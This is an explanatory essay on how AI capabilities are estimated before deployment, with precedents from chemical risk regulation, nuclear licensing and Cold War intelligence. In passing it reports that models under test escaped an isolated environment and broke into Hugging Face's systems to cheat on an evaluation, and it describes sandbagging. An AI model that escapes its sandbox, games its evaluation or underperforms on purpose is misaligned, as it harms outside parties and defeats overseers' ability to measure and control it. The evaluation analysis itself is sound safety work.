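# Pessimistic and realistic estimates of AI capabilities before deployment

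## What is estimated before deployment, and what can stay hidden

A pre-deployment assessment is a judgement, made before an AI system is released or widely used, of what the system can do and how dangerous that is. Most of these systems are general-purpose models, such as the large language models that run chatbots and coding agents. Their abilities come from training on very large bodies of data, not from being programmed one by one, so the developer has to find out what they are by trying the model on tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

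Testing a model before deployment produces an estimate of its abilities, which can be too high or too low. An assessor may report the most likely level of ability or a deliberately high one, and that choice can reverse the decision about whether to deploy the model.

### Who makes the assessment, and what depends on it

The developer assesses its own model first. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, the developer of a coding model compared it with human experts and with the leading open models on tests of hazardous knowledge. The model scored about the same as the experts and below the best open models.

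Some developers also let outside companies test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes how this security firm set an OpenAI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and on none in the top grade. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14%, 15% and 17%. (That the new model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the grading of difficulty is itself rough.)

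Governments run institutes for the same purpose, but these mostly depend on companies agreeing to give them access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models. The American counterpart also works through voluntary agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that in May 2026 those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it access before release, and that it had by then completed more than 40 assessments. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

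The assessment helps a developer decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Many of these decisions depend on a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies acted on a possibility they had not excluded, rather than on the most likely estimate of what the models could do. A developer can also slow its own development. Anthropic's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

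A good estimate does not guarantee a good decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three failures: testers may not detect an ability, they may misjudge what it means, or the people in charge may override an accurate result and deploy the model anyway. Better estimation fixes the first failure but does not prevent the third.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model that can write a working attack on a bank's servers but refuses nearly every request for one has high capability and a low propensity to help attackers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a model can therefore be dangerous without being misaligned, for example when it obediently helps a malicious user, and that a misaligned model isn't necessarily dangerous.

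Testers remove refusals so that the score reflects a model's skill more than its willingness. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the American companies supply government testers with versions that have reduced safeguards. The score therefore describes a different version from the one on sale. When AISI published a striking hacking result for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both statements can be true, because AISI had measured capability and OpenAI was talking about the risk from the product.

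Capability can never be measured entirely separately from propensity, because a system's tendencies affect its scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model that treats propensity as its own variable. It extends item response theory, the branch of psychometrics in which the chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance. A low score may therefore come from a system's tendencies as well as from a lack of ability.

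### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, unless it cheated. A model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base their argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* on this asymmetry. Success establishes the least a model can do (a lower bound), but failure does not establish the most it can do (an upper bound). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point using the older terms competence, which means having an ability, and performance, which means showing it.

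Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes better prompts, more computing budget, further training and a better harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for acting. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what the same model achieves with good elicitation. This gap can be large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which a new harness raised one model's score from 5% to 71%. A larger computing budget alone can also raise scores. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that performance was still rising with computing power and had not reached a plateau. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it scores below its ability because of its own strategy or because someone trained it to.

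Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's December result on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, which proves that they can do it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but this shows only that it did not get through with that harness and budget. AISI noted that a better harness, more money or a human guide could improve results.

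A test score is a lower bound on capability only with some qualifications. Scores carry sampling error, so a model that solves 40 of 100 tasks could easily have solved 35 or 45 of a different hundred. Cheating can also inflate a score. CSIS reports that, by OpenAI's preliminary account, the OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 did so to obtain information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A score that rests on stolen solutions is not a lower bound on the skill being tested. The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test. AISI's simulated network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an official of the UK's National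 Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Real networks may be harder or easier to compromise than the simulated one, and the same official thought that many were less secure.

When a model fails a test for a capability, that is evidence that it lacks the capability, and the evidence is stronger the more reliably the test detects the capability when it is present. If an assessor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a dangerous skill, failure on a test that would detect the skill 80% of the time lowers that probability to 17%. Failure on a test that would detect it only 30% of the time lowers the probability to 41%. Testers seldom know the detection rate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given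 harmful capability.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could give something like an upper bound on a model's capabilities when the worry is human misuse, because what matters then is the ability an attacker could draw out of the model. If the evaluators are better at this than any attacker, for instance because they can retrain the model and attackers cannot, their failure to find a dangerous ability is substantial evidence that attackers would fail too. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, and evaluators lose most of their advantage once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. The reasoning does not apply to a model that acts on its own account, since it might use abilities that no human tester found. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raised a similar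 objection to a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, but the developer claimed that the model lacked certain dangerous abilities altogether.

### Latent capability and undisclosed models

An assessor can miss two things. The first is latent capability, which is an ability that a known model has but that tests have not yet shown. The second is an undisclosed model, which a company or state has but which outsiders do not know about or cannot test.

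An assessor can reduce the uncertainty about a model's latent capability by giving it longer runs, building a better harness or retraining it on the dangerous task, then comparing the new score with the old one. Repeating these experiments over many models also shows how much a first round of tests usually misses. None of this helps with an undisclosed model, because the assessor has no model to run. The assessor must rely on indirect evidence, such as company disclosures, staff testimony, the usual delay between internal use and release, and purchases of chips and electricity. Each uncertainty therefore needs its own margin. Adding 20 points to the score of the best public model may be a sensible allowance for weak testing, but it gives no information about whether a company has a stronger undisclosed model, which would have latent abilities of its own.

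A model can be disclosed to one government but not to another. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that British access was restored after 17 days. During those 17 days, any model under American review was still undisclosed in Britain. The public has even less information. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a 2026 executive order set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities, under which the government asks developers for access up to 30 days before a first release to selected partners. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains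 hidden*. Officials may therefore have good measurements of a model whose capabilities everyone else has to guess.

### One model, three numbers

Suppose a developer tests a model on a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 40% of them. The developer's policy sets the capability threshold at 60%. The safety margin is the gap kept between the measured score and the threshold to allow for what testing missed, in this case 20 percentage points.

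Let "true ability" mean the share of tasks that the model would solve if a skilled team did everything possible to help it. Nobody knows this figure, but the assessor has beliefs about it. Leaving sampling error aside, suppose they look like this:

| True ability | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 40–45% | 20% | 20% |
| 45–50% | 30% | 50% |
| 50–55% | 20% | 70% |
| 55–60% | 12% | 82% |
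| 60–65% | 8% | 90% |
| 65–70% | 5% | 95% |
| 70–80% | 5% | 100% |

The lower bound is the score itself, 40%. The central estimate is the assessor's most likely or median value, and is usually what people mean by a "realistic" estimate. Here it is 50%, and the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. The pessimistic estimate is a deliberately high value, often the 95th percentile, and is 70% in the table. The probability that the model is above the threshold is 18%.

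The central estimate puts the model below the threshold and the pessimistic estimate puts it above, but both come from the same beliefs, so an assessor could publish both without contradiction. If the estimates aren't labeled, an official might mistake the pessimistic 70% for the most likely value, add another 20 points for caution, and arrive at 90%, a level to which the assessor gave no probability. Which estimate should govern the release depends on the consequences of being wrong.

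The table's accuracy also depends on the assessor's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated assessor gives many models an 18% chance of being above the threshold, about 18 in every hundred should later turn out to be above it. The same terms apply when the test result is not a percentage. One example is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

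A pessimistic estimate of capability assumes that the model can do more than the tests have shown. It is pessimistic about danger. The term can be confusing because, in discussions of the pace of AI, a pessimist is often someone who expects slow progress and weak systems. An assessor would consider a commentator who dismisses a new model as overrated to be an optimist. "Conservative" is also ambiguous, since it describes a high estimate of capability in a safety assessment but a low one in a forecast of progress.

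### Misses and false alarms

The assessor can miss a dangerous capability by judging it absent when it is present. In the example, this would mean clearing the model when its true ability is 65%. The assessor can also raise a false alarm by judging the capability present when it is absent, such as by imposing the stronger safeguards when the true ability is 50%.

When an estimate misses a capability, much of the harm falls on outsiders who had no say in the release. Bengio and colleagues observe that people other than the developer bear many AI-related harms, and that legal liability for these harms remains unclear. Outsiders can also be affected before any release, as in the July break-in. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment, but its models were able to leave it, and Hugging Face found the intruders in its systems.

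A false alarm delays the developer's sales and lets competitors gain ground. It also makes users wait, including some who defend computer systems against attacks. CSIS notes that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the attack in hours rather than days. An over-cautious restriction on hacking ability could take such tools away from the people who repair the damage. Bengio and colleagues add that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early, but can leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data.

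The developer makes the first estimate and has a reason to prefer a low one, because a false alarm harms it directly, while part of the harm from a miss falls on others. This does not show that developers bias their estimates, but it is a good reason to get a second opinion from someone with less at stake. Government institutes also face pressure. When officials of the American center began reporting informally to a White House office, critics told the Associated Press they worried that the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry.

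## When a cautious estimate is better than a central one

Suppose an assessor has a range of beliefs about a model's ability but may report only one figure. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can identify the best figure only once someone has stated how bad each kind of error is. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows what can happen when nobody has, by comparing three forecasters of a simulated, volatile asset price. A statistician knew the process behind the price and always reported its expected value. The other two ignored the process, one answering 5 every day and the other 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, but the forecaster who always answered 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error than she did, and the one who always answered 5 had a lower relative error. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the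 statistician's knowledge see the measure in advance and adapt the figure to it, neither constant guess did better on any measure.

A company that asks its testers for a "best estimate" of a model's ability risks the same confusion. One tester may report a mean, another a median and another a high percentile, and the company will think they disagree about the model when they have only reported different quantities. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes two ways to prevent this: state how errors will be penalized, or name the quantity wanted.

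### The quantile rule

Take a model's time horizon, measured in hours. Let each hour of underestimation cost a and each hour of overestimation cost b. Now imagine raising the estimate, x, by a tiny amount. If the true horizon is above x, the change shrinks an underestimate and saves money at the rate a. If the true horizon is below x, the change enlarges an overestimate and costs money at the rate b. The assessor should keep raising x while the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, and stop where they are equal. Write F(x) for the probability that the true horizon is no higher than x. At the stopping point,

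a × (1 − F(x)) = b × F(x), so F(x) = a / (a + b).

If each unit of underestimation does harm a and each unit of overestimation does harm b, the best single figure is the a/(a + b) quantile, which is the value with that share of the probability below it. When both errors are equally harmful, this is the 0.5 quantile, or median, and the assessor should report the central estimate. When underestimates are more harmful, the assessor should report a higher figure.

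For example, suppose an hour of underestimation is nine times as harmful as an hour of overestimation. The best estimate is then the 90th percentile of the assessor's beliefs. Suppose also that those beliefs follow a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. If the median is 10 hours and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.7, about two thirds of the probability lies between 5 and 20 hours. The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so the best estimate is 10 × e^(0.7 × 1.28), or about 24.5 hours.

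The expected cost of reporting different figures, with 1 as the cost of overestimating by an hour, comes out as follows:

| Figure reported | Hours | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 44 |
| 90th percentile | 24.5 | 23 |
| 95th percentile | 31.6 | 25 |
| 99.8th percentile | 73.5 | 61 |

For someone who thinks underestimates are nine times as bad as overestimates, reporting the median leads to almost twice the expected loss of reporting the best figure. Reporting the 95th percentile, which is slightly too high, adds very little loss, but reporting the 99.8th percentile is worse than reporting the median.

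Gneiting's general result implies that the rule's quantile is still best if the harm from an error rises with each doubling of the horizon instead of each hour. The rule fails when the harm grows faster than the error. If an underestimate of 20 hours is ten times as bad as one of 10 hours, the assessor should report a higher figure than the rule gives.

### When to add safeguards

Many deployment decisions don't need a single figure for capability at all. The developer either adds safeguards or doesn't. Let the safeguards cost C whether or not the dangerous capability is there, and let them avert a loss L if it is. With a probability p that the model has the capability, the expected benefit of the safeguards is p × L. They are worth adding when p × L exceeds C, which means when

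p > C / L.

In the earlier example, the assessor gave the model an 18% chance of being above the capability threshold. If the safeguards would avert a loss ten times their cost, the developer should add them at any probability over 10%, so it should add them here. If they would avert a loss only four times their cost, the probability would have to be over 25%, so the developer should not add them.

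This is the quantile rule in another form, because the probability of exceeding the threshold is more than 10% exactly when the 90th percentile is above the threshold. In the example, the 90th percentile was 65%, above the threshold of 60%, while the 75th percentile was below it. An official who compares the 95th percentile with a threshold is therefore acting as if the averted loss were twenty times the cost of the safeguards. The safety margins in company policies also imply a ratio of this kind, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

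L includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If attackers can get around them half the time, L halves and the probability of danger needed to justify the safeguards doubles. An ineffective safeguard may not be worth adding even to a model that is probably dangerous.

### How caution compounds

Assessors often build an estimate from several parts. They might start with a measured time horizon, then multiply it by separate allowances for a better harness, a larger computing budget, and further training. A careful assessor may be tempted to choose a high value for each.

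Suppose the three allowances are independent, each with a median of 1 and the same spread as before. The 95th percentile of each is e^(0.7 × 1.645), or about 3.16. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 31.6 times the median, but the allowances are unlikely to all be that high at once. When independent lognormal factors multiply, the variances of their logarithms add, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is 0.7 × √3, or 1.21. The 95th percentile of the product is therefore e^(1.21 × 1.645), or about 7.3 times the median.

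With a measured horizon of 10 hours, the assessor who stacks the allowances reports 316 hours, and the one who combines them properly reports 73. The stacked figure is near the 99.8th percentile, so there is about a one in 450 chance that the true value is higher. Under the quantile rule, it would suit someone who considered underestimates about 450 times as bad as overestimates. The 95th percentile corresponds to a ratio of 19. An assessor who wanted the true 95th percentile could set each allowance at about its 83rd percentile and then stack them.

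All of this assumes that the allowances are independent, which is doubtful for AI tests. A model that gains a lot from a better harness may also gain more from a larger budget, because the harness helps it use the extra time. If the logarithms of the three allowances have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the true 95th percentile is about 16.8 times the median. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 31.6 times the median and the stacked figure is correct. The assessor therefore has to estimate this correlation as well as the allowances. Testing the improvements together gives better evidence about it than testing them one at a time.

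### The case against building caution into estimates

The best-known criticism of cautious estimates came out of the regulation of cancer-causing chemicals in the United States, where regulators stacked cautious assumptions for years. In their 1986 article *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser described how the Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. Its assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the greatest individual risk, they assumed that some people spent their whole lives at the most polluted spot. They used data from the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that multiplying five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, gives 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who tried two alternative values for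 each of three factors got estimates that varied by a factor of 35,000. The agency's standard procedure would have produced a figure at the extreme end of that range.

They objected that this practice hides a value judgement. Politicians and the public should decide how much worse it is to miss a carcinogen than to control a harmless substance, but the assessors had already decided this through their choice of assumptions. The politically appointed heads of the agency usually saw only a "plausible upper bound", without the most likely figure or the range. The Mercatus Center (2012) repeated the complaint about 25 years later, arguing that risk assessments still contained policy choices that science could inform but not settle. Testers who quietly add 20 points to a model's score make a similar choice for the people the model might harm and for those who would benefit from it.

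Nichols and Zeckhauser also argued that caution distorts comparisons. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who restricts B may push people towards the more dangerous substance. Assessors tend to exaggerate the least understood risks the most. An assessor of AI systems could make this mistake when comparing a new model with an old one. If the assessor adds a large allowance to the new model's estimated risk because few people have tested it, and adds none to the old model's, a customer may keep using the old model when it is the more dangerous of the two.

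Something close to this nearly happened with petrol. In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol, expecting to protect about 150,000 children from potentially hazardous blood lead levels. Critics warned that the change would put more benzene, a carcinogen, into the air. The agency had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers who had breathed over a thousand times more of it than the public did, but its lead estimate included only effects seen near everyday levels, so the two figures were not comparable. The lead rule survived because even the exaggerated benzene risk was small, and because less lead would probably have reduced benzene emissions overall.

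Officials who learn that estimates are inflated may also start to discount them, each by a different amount, and nobody would then know how much caution the final decision contains.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report the range of possible risks and the probability of each, and policy makers to act on the expected value, which is the probability-weighted average. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes 10, the expected value is 1.9 per 100,000. This is about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 10 but nearly twice the most likely value of 1, so their argument doesn't support reporting the most likely value alone. They would have policy makers be cautious by placing a higher value on preventing a death, much as homeowners buy fire insurance without believing their houses will burn down.

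Their remedy needs some care when applied to AI, because expected capability is different from expected harm. In the earlier example, the average of the assessor's beliefs was about 52%, below the threshold of 60%. Someone who saw only that average would clear the model without knowing there was an 18% chance that it was over the threshold. If harm rises steeply near the threshold, the decision maker needs to know that probability and the size of the loss.

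Nichols and Zeckhauser's criticism of cautious estimates is strongest when the estimates are unlabelled, or when assessors pass them to people who will weigh the consequences of errors themselves. It is weaker when a fixed rule turns one number directly into a decision, because either the number or the rule must then account for how harmful each kind of error would be. Stating the percentile used and the relative harm of the errors avoids most of the problems they described.

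### Unknown probabilities and irreversible harm

The reasoning so far requires probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that several steps of a cancer assessment had no objective way to find them, so the only option was to ask a number of experts for subjective estimates. For a new kind of AI system, the experts may disagree too much for this to help. Suppose the most precise estimate an assessor can defend is "between 1% and 40%", and safeguards are worthwhile above 10%. The threshold rule then recommends safeguards at 40% but not at 1%.

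Under the maximin rule, a decision maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without needing probabilities. If safeguards cost 1 and fully prevent a possible loss of 10, the worst outcome is a loss of 1 with them and 10 without, so a developer following maximin adds them. The precautionary principle, common in environmental law, is looser. In its usual form, it holds that where harm may be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against it.

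Irreversibility strengthens the case for such rules. A developer can later lift restrictions on a model, but it cannot recall published weights. Some irreversible losses are also so large that the threshold rule becomes hard to use. If the loss is ten thousand times the cost of the safeguards, they are worth adding at any probability over 0.01%, and no test or panel of experts can reliably tell 0.01% from 0.1%. Planning for the worst case, as intelligence services have sometimes done with suspected weapons programmes, at least doesn't require that precision.

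Sunstein (2003) raises a serious objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, arguing that the principle "offers no guidance at all" and urging regulators to consider a wider range of risks. For example, the worst outcome of releasing an AI model that finds software flaws is that criminals use it to attack hospitals. The worst outcome of withholding it is that criminals get a similar model elsewhere and the hospitals have nothing to defend themselves with. A decision maker will find the principle decisive only if they ignore one of these outcomes.

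Maximin also ignores probabilities when the assessor does have them. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined two pesticides. The first will cause about 10 cancers a year. The second has a 5% chance of causing 100 a year and a 95% chance of causing none, so its expected number is 5. A regulator using maximin would approve the first, which doubles the expected number of cancers. For AI, the worst conceivable ability of an untested model also has no natural limit. If an assessor always assumes the worst, no test result can change the verdict, and the developer has little reason to test.

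Public alarm can have a similar effect. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* estimated what people would pay to reduce such risks and found that they overreacted to a novel threat. It warned that policies based on these reactions could divert resources from larger, known risks.

Where a decision can be revised, uncertainty may be a reason to go ahead. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, made this argument about the American drug regulator, which in their view worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about withholding a useful one. Suppose one product is known to have a 10% chance of causing an accident each year. Another has a 10% chance of being defective, in which case it causes an accident every year, and is otherwise perfectly safe. In the first year they are equally risky. Over ten years, the known product causes one accident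 on average, while the uncertain one causes only 0.1, because the regulator withdraws it after the first accident. This reasoning supports limited trials of AI models under close monitoring. It fails if the first accident is a catastrophe, if nobody would notice it, or if the developer cannot withdraw the product.

A less extreme rule than maximin is to take the highest probability that is defensible on the evidence, 40% in the example above, and apply the threshold rule to it. Test results can then affect the decision, because good results lower the top of the range. Full worst-case reasoning is easiest to defend when the harm would be irreversible, the precaution can be undone, and the precaution has no comparable worst case of its own. A short delay for more testing often meets these conditions, but a permanent ban on a whole kind of model may not.

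### How nuclear regulators changed their rule

Nuclear licensing is a useful precedent because regulators there required cautious estimates for over a decade and then offered an alternative. A water-cooled reactor has an emergency core cooling system, which sends water into the core if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. Operators can't test this by breaking the largest pipe of a working power station, so they have to calculate what would happen. American rules from January 1974 limited the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). An annex, Appendix K, prescribed features of the calculation, many of them deliberately cautious.

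By the 1980s, research had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than those operators calculated under Appendix K. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered where to build in caution if they allowed realistic models. The possibilities in an NRC options paper included lowering the temperature limit to cover the uncertainty, or keeping the limit and requiring operators to add the uncertainty to their results. Either would protect the public, but doing both would count the same uncertainty twice. An AI developer has the same choice between lowering a capability threshold and raising the estimate it compares with that threshold.

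The NRC's final rule, published in the Federal Register (1988), kept the limit and let operators use a realistic model if they estimated its uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits. Operators could also keep using Appendix K. In July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* still allowed both options, with the same 2,200 °F limit.

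NRC staff explained in *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide to the new route, that a model should predict the average of the experimental data rather than a bound on the data. If the model left something out, the operator should increase the stated uncertainty rather than bias the prediction. The result had to have a 95% probability of staying within the limit. Staff chose this level mainly because it was standard in similar engineering work, and did not derive it from the consequences of error. Because nobody knew the shape of the distribution, they suggested a margin of two standard deviations, slightly more than the 95th percentile of a bell curve requires.

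The new route still required cautious assumptions about the accident itself. The operator had to find the worst size of pipe break and assume that a piece of safety equipment failed at the same time. It could then calculate realistically what the water and the metal would do. An AI assessor could do the same by assuming a skilled, well-funded attacker and then estimating realistically how much the model would help.

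One member of the public objected that the NRC was only trying to save money and that large margins did no harm. A plant that could raise its power by 5% did stand to save between $18 million and $127 million in replacement energy. But the commission replied that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty shrinks, and that unnecessary ones use up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It also thought the choice of method would have little effect on public risk, because a large pipe break was very unlikely.

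Although Appendix K was meant to be cautious, researchers found that one of its approved equations was optimistic under certain conditions. It overestimated how quickly heat would leave the fuel, which made the core look cooler than it would be. The NRC let existing calculations keep the equation because the remaining assumptions were cautious enough to outweigh the error. This can be read as a point in favour of wide margins, which absorbed a mistake that nobody knew about in 1974. It also shows that assessors who stack cautious assumptions cannot tell how cautious the resulting estimate is until they have a realistic one to compare it with.

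### Whether AI tests meet the same conditions

The 1988 change was based on a lot of research. NRC's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, which summarised it, has 736 references. Engineers had equations for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum, and they compared their computer models with experiments in facilities of different sizes. They could measure the temperature of the cladding, which was the quantity the rule limited. NRC staff also had their own computer models for checking the operators' work.

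The method was less settled than this suggests. The commission described the technique for estimating uncertainty as "new and untried" outside one company's use of it. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in 10 CFR 50.46* (1988), the NRC's expert advisers supported the change but noted that staff had not yet demonstrated the technique for the phase when water refills the core. One member, Harold Lewis, added that the work confused uncertainty with probability distributions and needed professional statisticians. In the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the commission proposed new limits because researchers had found ways for the metal cladding to become brittle that decades of testing had not revealed.

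AI assessors have much less information to work with than nuclear assessors do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that developers have no blueprint from which to derive a system's behaviour, and that its outputs in a laboratory are unlikely to establish how it will behave elsewhere. Human attackers make this worse because, unlike water leaking from a broken cooling pipe, they learn. Someone whose first 100 attempts fail will change the next one, so treating the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of eventual success. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that classical risk assessment, such as that used for nuclear plants, assumes that engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance.

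The NRC's guide also warned operators against applying an equation outside the range of the data behind it, unless they allowed for the extra uncertainty. A developer testing its strongest model yet is usually working outside the range of its data. The guide rejected codes that could not be scaled up to a full-size reactor if they erred on the dangerous side. AI test scores tend to err on that side because they are lower bounds. By the NRC's standard, an assessor would have to correct a raw score for weak elicitation before using it as a realistic estimate of capability.

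In these respects AI testing resembles nuclear safety in 1974 more than in 1988, which favours wide margins for now. Assessors can still use numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends quantifying risks where possible, partly because numbers let assessors state how uncertain they are, but warns that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. AI testers can also retest the actual model with better elicitation, whereas nuclear engineers could not run a severe accident in a working power station. If testers recorded how far earlier tests fell short across many models, they would have a measured distribution of errors from which to choose a percentile.

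## How intelligence services judged hidden weapons programmes

Since the 1940s, intelligence services have been estimating weapons they could not inspect, and the United States has declassified enough of its estimates for historians to compare them with what other countries had. American analysts made large errors in both directions, and some of their worst overestimates came soon after an underestimate had embarrassed them. The record therefore does not support the view, often drawn from it, that services generally underestimate hidden capabilities because analysts can count only what they can see. An assessor could not correct for these errors by adding a standard amount to every estimate.

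Most of the evidence comes from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which give the common judgement of the CIA, the military intelligence branches and other American agencies, with dissents in footnotes.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005) shows in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that further analysis made this estimate more precise but less accurate. By July 1948, the analysts had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they described mid-1950 as the earliest date even "remotely possible". The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had repeated the 1953 date five days earlier, and the National Security Archive reports that CIA analysts did so again in September, three days before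 President Truman announced the test.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. The Americans and British controlled nearly all the high-grade ore, while the Soviets often had to use ore with a uranium content of 1–2%. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that Soviet reserves were small, so the analysts assumed that uranium would limit the whole programme. Then an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was in extracting uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw this implication but decided that the Soviets lacked the ore to sustain a project of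 that size. The Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western services knew nothing about.

The analysts had also worked out a worst case. They assumed that in June 1947 the Soviets had a small reactor running, as the Americans had in December 1942, and that they would continue at the American pace. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after starting their reactor, so the analysts put the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb at January 1950. The Soviets tested one four months earlier than that. They had started their first reactor in December 1946, so the analysts were about right on the pace but had assumed a starting point six months too late. A pessimistic estimate covers only the errors that the people making it have thought of, and these analysts had not allowed for the Soviets already being further along than they assumed.

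Historians differ on the deeper cause. Steury mentions a CIA scientist who blamed hubris, and suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, were not used to relying on informants. He adds that their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. Vince Houghton, whose book Jackson introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, blames poor organisation. A single general had run American intelligence on the German bomb during the war, but nobody had comparable authority over intelligence on the Soviet one.

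### The bomber and missile gaps

A year after the Soviet test, the CIA had gone from underestimating the Soviet nuclear programme to overestimating it. In August 1950 its analysts estimated that the Soviets had 25 bombs they could use against the United States. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

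Larger overestimates followed between 1955 and 1957, when the agencies projected that the Soviets would build 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as refuelling tankers. American analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they relied on assumptions about how many bombers the Soviet air force would want. The public heard of a "bomber gap" in the Soviets' favour. By 1958, photographs from U-2 spy planes and closer study of the factories had brought the estimate down.

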